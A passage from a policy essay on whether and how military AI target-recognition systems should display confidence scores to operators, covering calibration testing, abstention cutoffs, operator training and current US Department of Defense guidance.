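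Abstention can work with badly calibrated scores if they rank cases well, because testers can measure the error rate at each cutoff directly. System B, described earlier, ranks cases badly, so a cutoff between its two scores would hand over exactly the wrong alerts. If the display also shows scores for the cases the system answers, those scores need their own test. Ortiz cites 2022 work by Fisch and colleagues showing that systems that abstain can be poorly calibrated on the cases they answer.

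A cutoff may also stop working when the images get worse. When Ortiz cut the number of video frames from 18 to 6, the model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that confidence doesn't track how much evidence the model has, so a cutoff chosen on good video is unreliable on poor video. The paper's figures only partly support this, because at the same cutoff the error rate stayed at about 9% and the share answered fell to 53.7%, which is roughly what a good cutoff should do. The satellite-image tests described earlier are stronger evidence of the problem, because abstention barely helped under heavy cloud.

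A cutoff that keeps errors steady can still overload operators. When the share of cases the model answers falls from 63.7% to 53.7%, people have to judge 100 more of every 1,000 cases, and those images are harder for them too.

### Is an untested number worse than none?

Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) warn in *Trusted Partners* that too little trust in a capable system leads to disuse and lost time, while too much trust in a limited or untested one leads to overreliance. Withholding a score makes disuse more likely, because operators have to guess which alerts are strong, but showing an untested score makes overreliance more likely.

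Whether an imperfect score is worth showing depends on what operators would do without it. Suppose a system raises 100 alerts, 40 scored 0.95 and 60 scored 0.50, and a false action again costs nine times as much as a miss. The alerts scored 0.50 are right half the time. The table shows the total cost if the alerts scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time and if they are right only 75% of the time.

| What the operator does | Cost if 95% are right | Cost if 75% are right |
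|---|---|---|
| Follows the scores | 48 | 120 |
| Sees no scores and ignores every alert | 68 | 60 |
| Sees no scores and acts on every alert | 288 | 360 |

Using the score is better than ignoring every alert only if the alerts scored 0.95 are right more than 90% of the time, which is the decision threshold. Using even the badly inflated score is much better than acting on every alert. Withholding the score is therefore safe only if operators treat an alert without one as a reason to check, not to act.

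They might not do so unless their orders require it. The screen still shows the word "tank" when the number is removed, and the cadets in the West Point study changed some of their answers in response to advice that had no numerical score. A designer who withholds the score should at least show the system's overall hit rate from tests in similar conditions, if there is one.

When a mistaken action could kill someone, showing an untested score seems worse than showing none, provided the unit's procedures require an independent check. There is less reason to withhold the system's ranking for lower-stakes decisions, such as which images an analyst should open first. The designer can sort the images by score without displaying the numbers. The scores then need to rank the images well but don't need to be calibrated, and the analyst has no percentage to misread.

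Some outputs can't be tested well enough to justify showing any percentage. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College essay, Pfaff (2026) argues that measures such as calibration suit software that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can in principle check the answer. They are much less helpful for plans and judgments of enemy intent. A plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed despite bad reasoning. Pfaff still wants systems to make their uncertainty visible.

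Whether a score should be shown probably depends on whether the claim has a definite outcome, not on whether it concerns the present or the future. Testers can check a large collection of forecasts like "The convoy will cross the bridge by Friday" for calibration, because each has a definite outcome. The display should leave out the 85% in "This is the right plan, 85%" because there is no such outcome to compare it with.

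### Train the operator or limit the score?

In War on the Rocks, Eichler and Thompson argue for training operators in probability, with basic classes in statistics and psychology, so that soldiers neither hand their decisions over to the software nor abandon it after a mistake. Their example is the 2016 US presidential election, after which many people thought forecasts giving Donald Trump about a 30% chance had failed. An event with a 30% chance happens quite often, so one result is weak evidence against a forecast.

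They also want units to have "application translators", officers or non-commissioned officers who know computer science and statistics. A pilot with a technical question can ask an experienced maintainer, but contractors have most of the software expertise. A translator could explain a system to its operators, help fix it, and pass the operators' feedback to the developers.

In the opinion piece *Military AI*, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that no training can reliably prepare a person for a number whose meaning changes with context. Oktenli proposes attaching to every score the range of situations in which testers validated it, and showing whether the current case falls inside that range. If it doesn't, or if the calibrated score is too low for what is at stake, the system would automatically lose some of its authority to act and a person would have to decide. Buyers could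 write this into a contract and audit it.

Oktenli is also concerned with accountability. If an operator approves a recommendation because of a score they can't interpret, the record shows a human decision although the machine effectively made it. Better training wouldn't make that record more accurate unless it changed how the operator decides.

The two proposals address different errors. A score of 90% on alerts that are right 60% of the time will mislead even someone with perfect knowledge of probability. A score with carefully stated limits is of little use to someone who treats 59% as a near certainty. In the coloured-dots experiment, people learned to correct for an overconfident AI, but they had immediate feedback and the AI's error stayed the same. That result supports Oktenli's view for systems whose errors change with weather or terrain, and it supports training where errors stay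 the same.

The weak point in Oktenli's proposal is the check on whether a case falls inside the validated range. A system can easily compare the time, sensor and viewing angle with a list of tested conditions, but the radar tests showed that it can't so easily recognise a decoy or a new type of vehicle. The label "inside tested conditions" could make operators trust a wrong score more, so the display should list the conditions that were checked, such as "tested by day, at this angle, with this camera".

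Handing the decision to an operator does not guarantee a better one. An image too poor for the software may also be too poor for the operator, who then needs the option to wait or get another view.

### What US guidance asks for

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons sets no calibration requirement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that "provide transparent feedback on system status". The directive doesn't mention confidence scores, so a display could arguably meet the feedback requirement with a score whose calibration nobody has checked.

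The directive covers software that helps a weapon identify targets or cue them to an operator. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapon systems, so recognition software on a surveillance drone may fall outside it. It assigns one official to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, and these could naturally include a calibration limit.

The Department of Defense's more detailed rules of December 2024, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101), require test strategies to include measures "such as accuracy, precision, and recall". Calibration is not among the examples, and a system could do well on all three even if its confidence scores were badly inflated. But the manual also calls for additional measures that suit the system and its mission, so a programme could include calibration without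 a new rule.

Several of the manual's other requirements would make a calibration test more useful. Testers must hold back an independent set of cases that the developer never sees, including some unlike the training data. They must consider whether compressing the model changes its behaviour, and whether users can interpret its actions when it leaves its expected range. The manual doesn't yet apply to generative AI, so it excludes the language and vision-language models whose stated confidence varies so much.

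Two Department of Defense guidebooks followed in February and September 2025. Guidebooks explain how to meet the requirements set out in the department's manuals, according to CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre. The first, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), lists "calibrated trust" among the areas that testing should inform. Calibrated trust usually means that people rely on a system as much as its abilities justify. It is a different property from calibrated scores, and testers have to measure it by studying people. The second, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that remove human operators or greatly reduce their role.

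The directive is due to change. As of March 2026, its latest update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise it and ordered annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treats the pending update as a chance to tighten definitions. The deadline passed in early September, but there appears to be no public report of a new text.

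The revision may not make the rules stricter. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a separate order required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and says the order implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints.

A buyer could set a calibration requirement by contract without waiting for the new directive. For a decision with a threshold of 0.90, the contract could require that, in each condition where the display will show a score of about 0.95, at least 133 of 140 independent alerts with that score are correct. The display would show no number in any other condition.
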